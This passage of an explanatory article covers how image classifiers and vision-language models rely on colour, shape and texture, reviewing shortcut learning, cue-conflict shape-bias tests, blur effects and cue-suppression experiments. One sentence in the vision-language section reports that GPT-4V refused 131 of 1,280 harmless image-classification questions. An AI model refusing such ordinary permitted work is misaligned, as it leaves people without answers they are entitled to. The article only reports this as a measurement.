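# How image models depend on colour, orientation and texture, and how dataset confounds change that dependence

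## Background: cues, nuisance factors and confounds

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "school bus" or "fire engine". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples. Their accuracy can depend on properties that have little to do with what the object is, such as its colour, orientation or surface texture. A network may label a yellow school bus correctly but fail on the same bus painted white. Researchers have spent about a decade measuring the size of these effects and working out how much comes from the network and how much from the photographs it learned from.

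### From pixels to class scores

A digital colour photograph is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the strength of red, green and blue. A classifier runs these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output, and the last one produces a score for every class. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to one, by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Scores of 2.0 for "school bus", 1.0 for "fire engine" and 0.1 for "lorry" become roughly 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10.

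The layers contain adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights in small steps, using many labelled pictures, to reduce a penalty for wrong answers. A label such as "school bus" doesn't specify what makes something a school bus, so the network can learn to use any property of the picture that lowers the penalty.

A convolutional neural network (CNN) processes an image mainly with small filters, which are grids of weights. The course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)* from Stanford's CS231n give the example of a filter that is five pixels wide, five pixels high and spans all three colour channels, so it has 75 weights. The network slides the filter across the image and, at each position, multiplies the weights by the pixel values and adds the results to get one number. Together, these numbers map where the filter's pattern occurs. First-layer filters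 typically respond to edges at a particular angle or to blotches of colour, while filters in higher layers respond to larger patterns such as wheels. Using the same filter at every position greatly reduces the number of weights needed. In the first layer of the CNN that won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it reduced the number from 106 million to about 35,000. Because first-layer filters span the colour channels, colour enters the calculation from the first layer. Reusing filters also means that when a bus moves to the right, the network produces the same responses further to the right. This doesn't carry over to a bus that tips over, because a filter that detects vertical edges doesn't detect horizontal ones.

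The vision transformer (ViT), which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, has far fewer built-in assumptions about images than a CNN. It cuts the picture into square patches, turns each into a list of numbers, adds a code for the patch's position and feeds the sequence to a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. Self-attention lets every patch draw on every other patch from the first layer, whereas a CNN's early filters cover only a small neighbourhood, but the network has to learn from data even which patches lie next to each other. When trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, without strong regularisation, these transformers scored a few percentage points lower than CNNs of similar size. When trained on 14 million to 300 million pictures, they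 matched or beat the CNNs.

CLIP differs from both in how it learns, and its image encoder can be either a CNN or a vision transformer. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained two encoders together, one for images and one for text, on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. An encoder is a network that turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the input. For each batch of *N* captioned pictures, training moves the vectors of the *N* true pairs closer together and those of the *N*² − *N* false pairs further apart. To classify a new picture, CLIP encodes the names of the candidate classes and picks the name whose vector is closest to the picture's. Used this way, CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard CNN, without training on any of the 1.28 million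 labelled examples used to train ResNet-50.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. In a common design, an image encoder converts the image into vectors, which a language model processes together with the words of a question. A VLM has no fixed list of classes unless the question contains one, so its answer can change with the wording as well as with the image. This makes it harder to compare a VLM fairly with a classifier.

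### Factors, cues and the yellow school bus

A factor of variation is an attribute of an image that can, in principle, change while the others stay the same, such as hue, size, pose, lighting or texture (the fine, repeating pattern of a surface). *DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai et al., 2021) calls the values of a factor its factor classes, so "red" and "green" are classes of hue. Everyday object classes combine values of several factors. For example, an elephant's grey colour, shape and skin texture nearly always appear together.

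Orientation covers two factors that are easy to mix up, in-plane rotation and viewpoint. In-plane rotation turns the whole picture, as when a photograph hangs sideways. Viewpoint is the direction from which the camera faces the object. Changing the viewpoint can bring new surfaces into the picture, which in-plane rotation never does. Changing the object's pose by turning it has much the same effect as moving the camera. A class's canonical view is the one from which people usually photograph it.

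A hypothetical training set has 10,000 vehicle photographs. Of these, 1,000 show school buses, all yellow, and 9,000 show cars, lorries and coaches in every colour, including 450 yellow ones. The task is to tell school buses from the rest. A cue is a piece of image information that a model can use to predict the label. The cues here include the long box shape, the row of windows, the lettering above the windscreen and the yellow paint.

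The paint is also a confound, a factor that correlates with the label in the training data but does not define the class. A school bus painted white is still a school bus. Statisticians use the related word "confounder" more strictly, for a common cause of two things. In that sense, the confounder here is the vehicle's job, which explains both its label and its paint. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (TU Darmstadt, 2024) recommends keeping "confounder" for the causal sense, but some machine-learning papers use it for the misleading factor itself.

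The rule "if it is yellow, it is a school bus" correctly classifies all 1,000 buses and 8,550 of the other vehicles in the 10,000 photographs, for an accuracy of 95.5%. It would do about as well on new photographs from the same source, but it would miss every bus if the buses were repainted white. A rule like this is a shortcut, because it uses a confound and fails when the correlation changes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that work on test data from the same distribution as the training data but break down on data that differ systematically from it.

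In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit those pictures: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by location. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions no longer matched the classes, so it had learned location. The network was fully connected, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network (CNN) could not have taken this shortcut. Architecture can therefore prevent some shortcuts, but a CNN has no comparable protection against relying on yellow paint.

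### When a factor is a nuisance

A nuisance factor is one that should not affect the answer to the task at hand. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) instead defines a nuisance purely statistically, as any variable that affects the image but has zero mutual information with the label, meaning that knowing the variable does not reduce uncertainty about the label. Colour roughly fits this definition when the task is to tell chairs from cars, since both come in all colours.

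In the imaginary training set, learning whether a vehicle is yellow removes about 0.34 of the 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether it is a school bus. Colour is so informative there that the statistical definition does not count it as a nuisance, even though we would want a classifier to be able to recognise school buses without it. People have to decide which factors ought to matter from the purpose of the task, because statistics computed from the training set cannot determine this.

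Whether a cue is useful or a nuisance depends on the task. Colour can matter a great deal in diagnosing a skin lesion. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) names dermatology and the study of tissue under the microscope as fields whose tasks often require reading colour, and its measurements on medical images support this. Orientation also matters in some tasks and not in others, since a bus turned on its side is still a bus but a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. An experiment that finds a model sensitive to colour therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has a fault.

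### Reliance, preference and sensitivity

"This model depends on colour" can mean at least three different things, and a good deal of confusion in the literature comes from running them together. Reliance is how much accuracy a model loses when a cue disappears or weakens. Preference is which cue the model follows when two cues point to different classes. Sensitivity is how well it recognises a class from one cue alone. Here are two invented models, tested on school buses:

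| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| School buses recognised in colour photographs | 95% | 95% |
| The same photographs in greyscale | 93% | 60% |
| Cars repainted school-bus yellow: answers "school bus" / "car" / other | 70 / 20 / 10 | 15 / 75 / 10 |
| Plain yellow patches labelled "school bus" | 30% | 80% |

Whether Model A or Model B relies more on colour depends on the test. Model A loses only 2 points in greyscale, where the shape of a school bus is enough to identify it and nothing contradicts that shape. But when yellow paint and the shape of a car conflict, Model A's answer matches the paint in 70 of the 90 cases where it matches either cue, a colour preference of 78%. Model B loses 35 points in greyscale, perhaps because a grey school bus looks much like a coach. It recognises the colour well in isolation, yet its colour preference is only 17%, or 15 of the 90 answers that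 match either cue.

The well-known claim that CNNs favour texture over shape rests on cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. Two objections bear on this claim. Burgert and colleagues distinguish preference from reliance, because a cue may win a conflict by being more conspicuous in the test image without being the one the model needs on ordinary photographs. Preference also differs from sensitivity. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note that a preference score is a ratio, so a model's preference for shape can rise merely because it has become worse at recognising texture.

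### Two ways to report a loss of accuracy

Suppose a model gets 90% of the original pictures right and 72% of the altered ones. Burgert and colleagues use relative accuracy, which is the altered figure divided by the original, or 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80. The accuracy gap is the altered figure minus the original, or 72 − 90 = −18 percentage points. *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues, 2022) reports accuracy gaps between objects in their usual settings and the same objects with one factor changed.

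The accuracy gap and relative accuracy can rank models differently. In that 2022 experiment, which trained only a simple linear classifier on top of each network, changing an object's pose lowered CLIP's accuracy by 42.4 points from 72.2%, and lowered the accuracy of a model called MAE by only 13.8 points from 21.1%. MAE has the smaller gap, but it also had much less accuracy to lose. Relative accuracy, the accuracy after the change divided by the accuracy before it, is about 0.41 for CLIP and 0.35 for MAE, so CLIP ranks higher on that measure.

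Guessing can also inflate relative accuracy. If the 90% and 72% come from a test with two equally common classes, blind guessing already gives 50%. To compare datasets, Burgert and colleagues therefore rescale relative accuracy so that chance is 0 and the original accuracy is 1. On that scale the model keeps (72 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.55 of its performance, compared with 72 / 90 = 0.80 without rescaling.

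### Invariance and equivariance

A model is invariant to a factor if its output stays the same when the factor changes. If a classifier gives the same scores for a bus in yellow, white and green, it is invariant to the colour of that bus. Equivariance is a looser requirement, and people usually apply it to the network's internal representation, which is the numbers in its intermediate layers. These numbers may change with the factor, but they must do so predictably, so that the representation keeps the information about the factor.

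*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) defines equivariance and invariance formally. Let φ(*x*) be the representation of image *x*, and *gx* the image after a transformation *g*, such as a quarter turn. The representation is equivariant to *g* if a single map *M* satisfies φ(*gx*) ≈ *M*φ(*x*) for every image. Invariance is the special case in which *M* changes nothing. Lenc and Vedaldi also want *M* to be simple, for instance linear. Any representation from which the image could be reconstructed has some map *M*, however complicated, so knowing that one exists tells us little about how usable the information is.

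*Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) illustrates the difference with a Sobel filter, an edge detector that responds to brightness changes in one direction. The paper applies the filter to every possible black-and-white image of four by four pixels and compares each output with the output for a rotated copy of the image. The score is 1 when each output fully determines the other. A half turn scores 1 because the filter's response only moves and switches sign, so no information is lost even though the filter is not invariant. A quarter turn scores 0.195 because the filter then picks up a different set of edges. A score below 1 rules out equivariance, but a score of 1 does not prove it, since two outputs can determine each other without following one consistent rule of transformation.

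Eulig and colleagues argue against requiring invariance to a nuisance factor throughout the network. Training on randomly recoloured pictures until colour no longer predicts the label removes the yellow-paint shortcut, but the resulting model may lose colour information that it needs for an unfamiliar object. They would prefer a network that represents colour explicitly and does not confuse it with shape. Such a classifier could give the same answer for a white school bus and a yellow one while retaining the paint colour for tasks that need it.

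## Testing texture against shape with conflicting images

A car painted school-bus yellow sets colour against shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) describes a large test that sets texture against shape instead. Its best-known image combines the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored the original cat photograph 71.1% for "tabby cat" and a patch of elephant skin 81.4% for "Indian elephant". It scored the combined image 63.9% for "Indian elephant", and its top three answers included no kind of cat. People mostly identify such images by their shape.

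### How the test works

Geirhos and colleagues made the conflicting images from 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 classes such as bear, bottle, car and oven, and 48 texture images, three per class. For animals, the texture image was typically a patch of skin or fur. Manufactured objects seldom have such a distinctive surface, so for these they mostly used pictures of many copies side by side, such as rows of bottles. They kept only images that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

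Style transfer then combined the two kinds of image. The method uses a trained network's filter responses and changes the pixels of a picture little by little until it meets two targets. The responses at each position should resemble those to the object photograph, which preserves the layout. The picture's texture statistics should resemble those of the texture image. These statistics form a table called the Gram matrix. Its entry for filters *i* and *j* is

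*G*ᵢⱼ = Σₚ *F*ᵢ(*p*) · *F*ⱼ(*p*),

where *F*ᵢ(*p*) is the response of filter *i* at position *p*. Because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix records which patterns occur together and discards where they occur.

Later papers give the size of the test as either 1,280 or 1,200 images, and both figures are right. Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of a shape class with a texture class, or 1,280 in total. In 16 of those pairings, the two classes are the same, such as a bicycle with a bicycle texture. They excluded these 80 images from the analysis because shape and texture don't conflict, leaving 1,200.

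Ten people took the main test. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limits further processing in the brain, which makes the comparison with the networks fairer. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The experimenters told them that there was no right or wrong answer and gave instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture. The networks received the same images, and the experimenters mapped their 1,000 ImageNet classes to the 16 broader categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

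As with the colour preference of the school-bus models, only answers that match one of the two cues count. If *n*ₛ answers name the shape's class and *n*ₜ name the texture's class, then

shape bias = *n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ).

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 0.959 |
| AlexNet | 0.429 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.312 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.221 |
| VGG-16 | 0.172 |

All four networks are CNNs trained on ImageNet, and all followed texture more often than shape. A score near 0.5 is harder to interpret than theirs, because an observer who clicked at random would match each cue on about one image in 16 and also score about 0.5.

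### What the ratio leaves out

Kim and colleagues give an example of two models with the same shape bias. One names the shape's class on 8% of the images and the texture's class on 2%, so its shape bias is 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.80. The other's figures are 80% and 20%, so its shape bias is 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.80. With 1,200 images, the first score is based on 120 answers and the second on all 1,200. The score doesn't show that the first model names neither class on 90% of the images, so the two accuracies should be reported alongside it.

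Kim and colleagues also saw shape bias rise as ImageNet accuracy fell. This happened when they quantised ResNets, storing each network's numbers at progressively lower precision, from 32 bits down to 2.

Measured shape bias also depends on which answers the test permits. Suppose a network's first three guesses are rabbit, cat and dog, but the test permits only cat and dog. The result is recorded as "cat", although the network's first guess was "rabbit". In Kim and colleagues' comparison, CNNs matched the shape on an average of 4% of the images and the texture on 21% when every ImageNet class was available. When only a preselected subset of classes counted, the same networks matched the shape on 20% of the same images and the texture on 30%. Those averages correspond to shape biases of 0.16 and 0.40.

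Researchers using this test have reached opposite conclusions about whether a preference for shape goes with better accuracy on ordinary photographs. Kim and colleagues reproduced both results. Higher accuracy went with a preference for texture among ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained, but with a preference for shape among different architectures trained with the same strategy.

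### Objections to the images

Burgert and colleagues argue that the design pushes networks towards texture and people towards shape. They object partly that style transfer copies the source's colours and fragments of its contours along with its texture, so a boat with "chair texture" has recognisable bits of chair on it. The problem is clearest for manufactured objects, because their texture images already consist of whole objects. Geirhos and colleagues knew this, and argued that many bottles side by side work as a texture even though a single bottle has a shape. But a network that answers "bottle" to such a picture may be recognising small bottles.

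Kim and colleagues tested how well the two cues separate by comparing networks' accuracy on each class in the mixed images with their accuracy on silhouettes and edge drawings of that class. Accuracy on the shape cue correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, so the cue conveys local contours better than overall form. Accuracy on the texture cue also correlated with the shape measures, which it should not do if the texture contained no shape information.

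Texture also takes up more of the picture, because style transfer repaints the white background along with the object. An aeroplane with clock texture, for example, sits in a field of clock texture. Burgert and colleagues point out that CNNs combine local evidence from all positions, which gives the texture class an advantage unrelated to any preference for texture. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled the silhouette of one object with the texture of another and left the background white. People still favoured shape, while the CNNs' texture bias became weaker. Geirhos and colleagues warn that these pictures separate shape and texture less clearly than the style-transfer ones. However, a filled silhouette lacks the contours inside the object, which should make its shape harder to recognise, so the weaker texture bias fits the objection about backgrounds rather well.

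The objection to the human results is that the icons on the response screen showed the outline of each category, so someone unsure whether to answer "cat" or "elephant" could compare those outlines with the one in the picture. In another control, Geirhos and colleagues told ten people to ignore the shape and click on the texture's category, and these people still showed a substantial shape bias. That may show how hard it is to ignore shape, but this group used the same response screen, so the icons could also have contributed to the bias.

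Many of the cues are also hard to make out. Geirhos and colleagues noted that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. Style transfer offers no direct control over how strongly each source comes through. Kim and colleagues show a keyboard with elephant texture in which the keyboard is barely visible. They also asked 88 people to name either the shape or the texture in a sample of the images, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. People who can't tell what a texture is supposed to be will answer with the shape regardless of which cue they prefer, which may account for some of the human score of 0.96.

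### The case for the test

Geirhos and colleagues also tested networks on silhouettes and edge drawings, where CNNs did much worse than people. But a CNN trained on photographs might fail on a line drawing simply because it has never seen one. Mixed images address this problem because their statistics are closer to those of photographs. They also contain a texture the network can recognise, so its answers are informative even when it misses the shape.

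The choice of source images also rules out the simplest explanation for a texture answer, that the network couldn't recognise the object in the first place. All four networks had correctly classified every object photograph and every texture image, so a network that answered "elephant" to the mixture had recognised the same cat in the original photograph. Style transfer may still have altered the cat too much for the network to use its shape.

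The result also held in several variations. People told to answer by shape gave almost the same answers as people given neutral instructions. CNNs much deeper, wider or smaller than the original four showed the texture bias, and so did a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different photograph collection. Training also affects the score. A ResNet-50 trained on images whose textures came from random paintings scored 0.81, against 0.22 for the standard version, even though its training images were made with a different style-transfer method from the test images.

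Together, these results are good evidence that ImageNet-trained CNNs and people respond very differently to these pictures. The difference between roughly 0.2 and 0.96 is probably too large for the icons or the background to explain fully. The results are much weaker evidence about how CNNs recognise ordinary photographs, and Burgert and colleagues found far less dependence on texture when they suppressed one cue at a time.

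### Blurring the input changes the score

Priyank Jaini and colleagues reported in 2023 that Imagen, Google's text-to-image generator, had a shape bias of 0.99, one of the highest scores on the test. A generator can be used to classify a picture by adding noise to it and checking which class name best helps the model remove the noise. They suggested that generative training, or the noise involved in it, might be responsible for the high score. If so, that would hint that human vision also works partly by generating what it expects to see.

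Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, noticed a more mundane difference, which is that Imagen shrinks the test images from 224 by 224 pixels to 64 by 64. Shrinking a picture removes fine detail such as fur (high spatial frequencies) and keeps broad areas of light and dark (low spatial frequencies). Operations that do this, including shrinking and blurring, are called low-pass filters.

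They tested OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, an openly available CLIP model with no generative training, without changing its weights. In one condition they shrank the test images to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged them again. In another they applied a Gaussian blur with a width (σ) of 2.5 pixels, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. In a third they applied a filter whose mix of frequencies was optimised to make the model's errors as similar as possible to people's.

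| Observer | Shape bias | Error consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| OpenCLIP, unfiltered | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP, optimised filter | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.73 |

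Shape bias is measured on the conflict images. The other two columns cover a benchmark of 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. Error consistency measures whether two observers fail on the same pictures. If they agree (both right or both wrong) on a share *p*ₒ of the pictures, and would agree on a share *p*ₑ by chance given their accuracies, their error consistency is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ). For example, two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of pictures by chance. If they agree on 80%, their error consistency is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38.

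Blurring alone raised the shape bias of a fixed model from 0.60 to the human level. It also raised error consistency from 0.28 to 0.37, halfway between Imagen's 0.31 and the 0.43 found between people, but lowered accuracy by 6 points. Heavier blur kept raising shape bias, but error consistency eventually fell again.

The effect appeared in nearly all the other models Wolff and colleagues tested, including ResNets, vision transformers and other versions of OpenCLIP. An ordinary ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 0.8 without further training when its input images were blurred by 3 pixels. Jaini and colleagues had reached 0.78 by retraining a ResNet-50 on noisy images. The optimised filter also passed mainly low frequencies, although its results are somewhat inflated because it was optimised on the same images used for the final measurement.

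Wolff and colleagues attribute the gain in error consistency to the limits of human eyesight. The optics of the eye and the first stages of neural processing weaken fine detail, particularly in a brief glimpse. For an image that fills three degrees of the visual field for 200 milliseconds, the Gaussian blur that best approximates human contrast sensitivity has a width of about 2.5 pixels, the same as the blur in the table. Filtering the images with the human sensitivity curve gave an error consistency of 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from the result with the best blur. If this explanation is right, the networks in the original comparison received fine texture that the human participants mostly could not see. It is unknown whether the match would hold for longer viewing, because people then make few errors, and those errors are more random.

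High accuracy also limits how human-like a model can be on this benchmark, because a model that makes no errors can't fail on the same pictures as people. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible error consistency is 0.674, at an accuracy of 0.67, and that this limit falls to 0 as accuracy approaches 100%.

The experiment changed CLIP's input but not Imagen. It shows that low resolution is enough to produce most of Imagen's score, but not that generative training contributed nothing. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that it can contribute. They trained networks with the same architecture and data, varying only the balance between predicting labels and modelling which images are probable. Shape bias rose with the weight on modelling image probability, and the best mixed networks came close to 0.7.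 The purely generative network had no training in categorising, so its score was unreliable.

A network's measured shape bias therefore depends on the test conditions as well as its weights. The same OpenCLIP weights score 0.60, 0.91 or 0.96 depending on how the image is preprocessed, and some of the rise may only reflect a weaker texture cue. Comparing scores from two papers makes little sense without knowing the input resolution, preprocessing and answer options. Even the human score of 0.96 was measured under specific conditions, with small images shown for 200 milliseconds.

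### Vision-language models

Testing a VLM also involves choosing how to prompt it. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested a range of VLMs on the conflict images in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, the model picked which of the 16 class names best described the image. In the captioning version, the model wrote a short description, and a separate text encoder matched it to the class name closest in meaning.

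Shape bias ranged from 0.53 to 0.74 in multiple choice, compared with 0.22 for an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and 0.96 for humans. Models that could do both tasks averaged 0.62 in multiple choice and 0.64 in captioning. The share of answers that matched either cue was lower in captioning (71%) than in multiple choice (79%), mainly because some captions were too generic to name any class. GPT-4V, OpenAI's model at the time, refused to answer 131 of the 1,280 multiple-choice questions, while the other models refused fewer than 1%. The shape bias calculation excludes refusals, so GPT-4V's score does not reflect them.

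CLIP ViT-L/14, a common image encoder in VLMs of that period, has a shape bias of about 0.60 by itself, so most of the difference between the VLMs and the old CNNs was already present in the encoder. Gavrikov and colleagues compared 11 VLMs with their own encoders. Only four differed significantly in shape bias, with two higher (by 0.04 and 0.07) and two lower (by 0.04 and 0.10). This gives little support to the idea that adding a language model generally makes a system more shape-biased. But the language model did change individual answers, since the VLMs and their encoders often failed on different images.

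It also made the answers more one-sided. In the three models whose probabilities they could read, Gavrikov and colleagues found that one option usually received nearly all the probability. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the class of the losing cue didn't rank second in 70.7% of cases. When a VLM answers "cat" for the cat with elephant skin, its output therefore gives little sign that it also detected the elephant texture.

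Prompts changed the models' shape bias only to a limited extent. Gavrikov and colleagues asked models to identify the shape or the texture, tried synonyms for both words, and had a language model search for wordings that raised or lowered the bias. Shape bias ranged from 0.49 to 0.72, with little change in accuracy. Asking for texture usually had more effect than asking for shape, perhaps because the models already leaned towards shape under a neutral question. The search used the test images, so it shows that such prompts exist but not how well they would work on new images. Instructions had a limited effect on people too. In the original experiment, telling them to ignore shape lowered their shape bias from 0.96 to about 0.70.

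Those VLMs date from 2023 and early 2024. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4, on seven other conflicts. None is between shape and texture, so the results don't directly update the older scores. The closest is a frequency conflict, which combines the coarse structure of one photograph with the fine detail of another. People chose the coarse object in 79.5% of the answers that matched either object, and no model did so in more than 61.0%. The Gemma models leaned slightly towards the fine detail. A strong human preference for coarse structure typically means that the image was small or viewed from far away, so the preference here may also depend on viewing conditions.

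How well prompts steered the newer models depended on the type of conflict. With optimised wording, four models picked the object on the left, right, top or bottom almost 100% of the time when asked to. They could also follow or ignore text written across a picture in over 96% of cases. In the frequency conflict, the best prompts got them to choose the coarse object only 57% to 68% of the time. Prompts had even less effect when an image combined three photographs, one in each colour channel. Showing the models five worked examples hardly helped with any of the conflicts. Larger models in the Qwen3.5 family were easier to steer on average, which the 2024 study had not found when it compared two sizes of language model.

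Part of the reason is what reaches the language model. Gavrikov and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to predict both objects' classes from each layer of the VLMs. Accuracy peaked at 96% to 99% for left against right, top against bottom, and object against text, but never exceeded 72% for coarse against fine detail. They then added 32 trained vectors to the image patches inside the vision encoder, leaving the model unchanged. With these vectors, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3.5-9B chose the coarse object about 99% of the time. A separate set of vectors made them choose the fine detail in 98.7% and 87.4% of cases, respectively.

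## Testing reliance by removing or isolating a cue

Conflict images, such as the cat with elephant skin, measure which cue a network prefers. Burgert and colleagues instead measured how much networks rely on each cue by weakening one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and recording how much accuracy remained. They concluded that ImageNet-trained CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture and depend mainly on local shape. Two other groups used different image operations and got the opposite ranking of shape and texture.

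### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues chose two operations for each cue. For shape, patch shuffling cuts the picture into a square grid and puts the pieces back in random positions. Patch rotation turns each piece in place, which breaks the contours that run between pieces. A coarse grid mainly disrupts global shape, the arrangement of an object's large parts, while a fine grid also breaks up local shape, such as the outline of a wheel or an ear.

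Gaussian blur and bilateral filtering both suppress texture. Gaussian blur softens contours as well as fur. A bilateral filter gives most weight to nearby pixels of similar colour, so it smooths the fur but largely keeps the boundary between a dark cat and a pale wall. Greyscale conversion removes colour completely, while channel shuffling swaps the red, green and blue values, so a yellow bus may come out magenta.

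The comparison with people used 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday classes. Most were those that an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classified most confidently, so the set was largely easy examples. Each photograph had five versions: the original, a 3 × 3 shuffle, a 6 × 6 shuffle, a bilateral-filtered copy and a greyscale copy.

Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of noise. Participants then picked a class from a grid of written names or clicked "not clear". Written names avoid the hint towards shape that the outline icons in the conflict experiment may have given. A network was counted as correct only if it gave the right class more than half of the probability.

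These are the relative accuracies, with 1 meaning no loss:

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| CLIP, vision transformer | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The standard ResNet-50 lost 20% of its accuracy under the texture filter and 72% under the fine shuffle. Burgert and colleagues take this as evidence that it depends mainly on local shape. The same architecture did much better with a modern training recipe, so its weakness isn't a fixed property of CNNs. Some of that gain may be specific to this test, though, because modern recipes often erase or replace patches of the training pictures, which exposes the network to something like shuffling. Modern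 training also doesn't always help. EfficientNet, another CNN with a modern recipe, lost 76% of its accuracy under the fine shuffle.

Of the 12 networks in the study, CLIP came closest to people in every condition except colour removal, where EfficientNet was slightly closer. CLIP differs from the standard ResNet-50 in its architecture, its training data and its use of captions, so the experiment can't show which of these differences matters most.

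The cues ranked in the same order on the full 1,000-class ImageNet task, where a ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy under the texture filter and 24% under the fine shuffle. Local shape mattered more than texture for 88% of the classes. The exceptions included corn, zebras, guacamole and stone walls, which depended unusually little on local shape. But weakening texture reduced accuracy by 38%, nearly twice the 20% loss in the 16-class test. Tests with easy pictures and broad classes therefore probably understate how much this network relies on texture.

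### The operations differ in strength

A cue can seem unimportant because the network doesn't need it, or because the operation meant to remove it left most of it in the image. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each cue remained after their operations, using two measures of texture (local contrast and fine detail) and two of shape (how well edges and brightness gradients match the original). On a scale where the original photograph scores 1, the bilateral filter left 0.52 of the texture measure and 0.80 of the shape measure. The 6 × 6 shuffle left only 0.18 of the shape measure, so it removed much more of the shape than the filter removed of the texture.

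Even this comparison is only approximate, because half of the texture measure and half of the shape measure may not be equally useful for recognising a cat. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) give the example of moving a whole photograph five pixels sideways, which sharply lowers its shape score but leaves the object just as easy to recognise.

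Shuffling also adds straight lines where unrelated pieces meet. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied those lines onto unshuffled photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, the lines alone reduced the standard ResNet-50 to 0.54, and the full shuffle reduced it to 0.07. ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN, kept 0.91 with the lines and 0.35 with the shuffle. Scrambling clearly causes most of the drop for ConvNeXtV2, but much of ResNet-50's apparent dependence on local shape may be a reaction to the grid lines. The overlaid lines also interrupt some contours, so the control doesn't completely separate the two effects.

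These problems affect comparisons between cues much more than comparisons between observers, because people and networks saw the same filtered pictures. The standard ResNet-50 lost 20% of its accuracy where people lost 2%, and it lost 72% under the fine shuffle, where people lost 24%. It therefore tolerates the loss of either cue much less well than people do, regardless of which cue it relies on more. The finding on colour is also fairly secure, because greyscale conversion removes all the colour and still reduced the network's accuracy by only 8%.

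Supporting the claim that CNNs "are not biased towards texture" requires either equally strong interventions on each cue or a ranking of cues that stays the same when the interventions change.

### Two studies with the opposite ranking

Jiang and colleagues tried to put blur and distortion on a common scale. They described each photograph by its fine and coarse patterns in 21 regions, using fixed formulas rather than a trained network. They then found the combinations of these measurements that best separated 16 classes in the unaltered photographs. On those combinations, class separability *J* is the spread between the class averages divided by the spread within the classes. The damage done by an operation is

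SDI = 1 − *J*(altered) / *J*(original),

where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. If separability falls from 5 to 3, for example, the SDI is 0.4.

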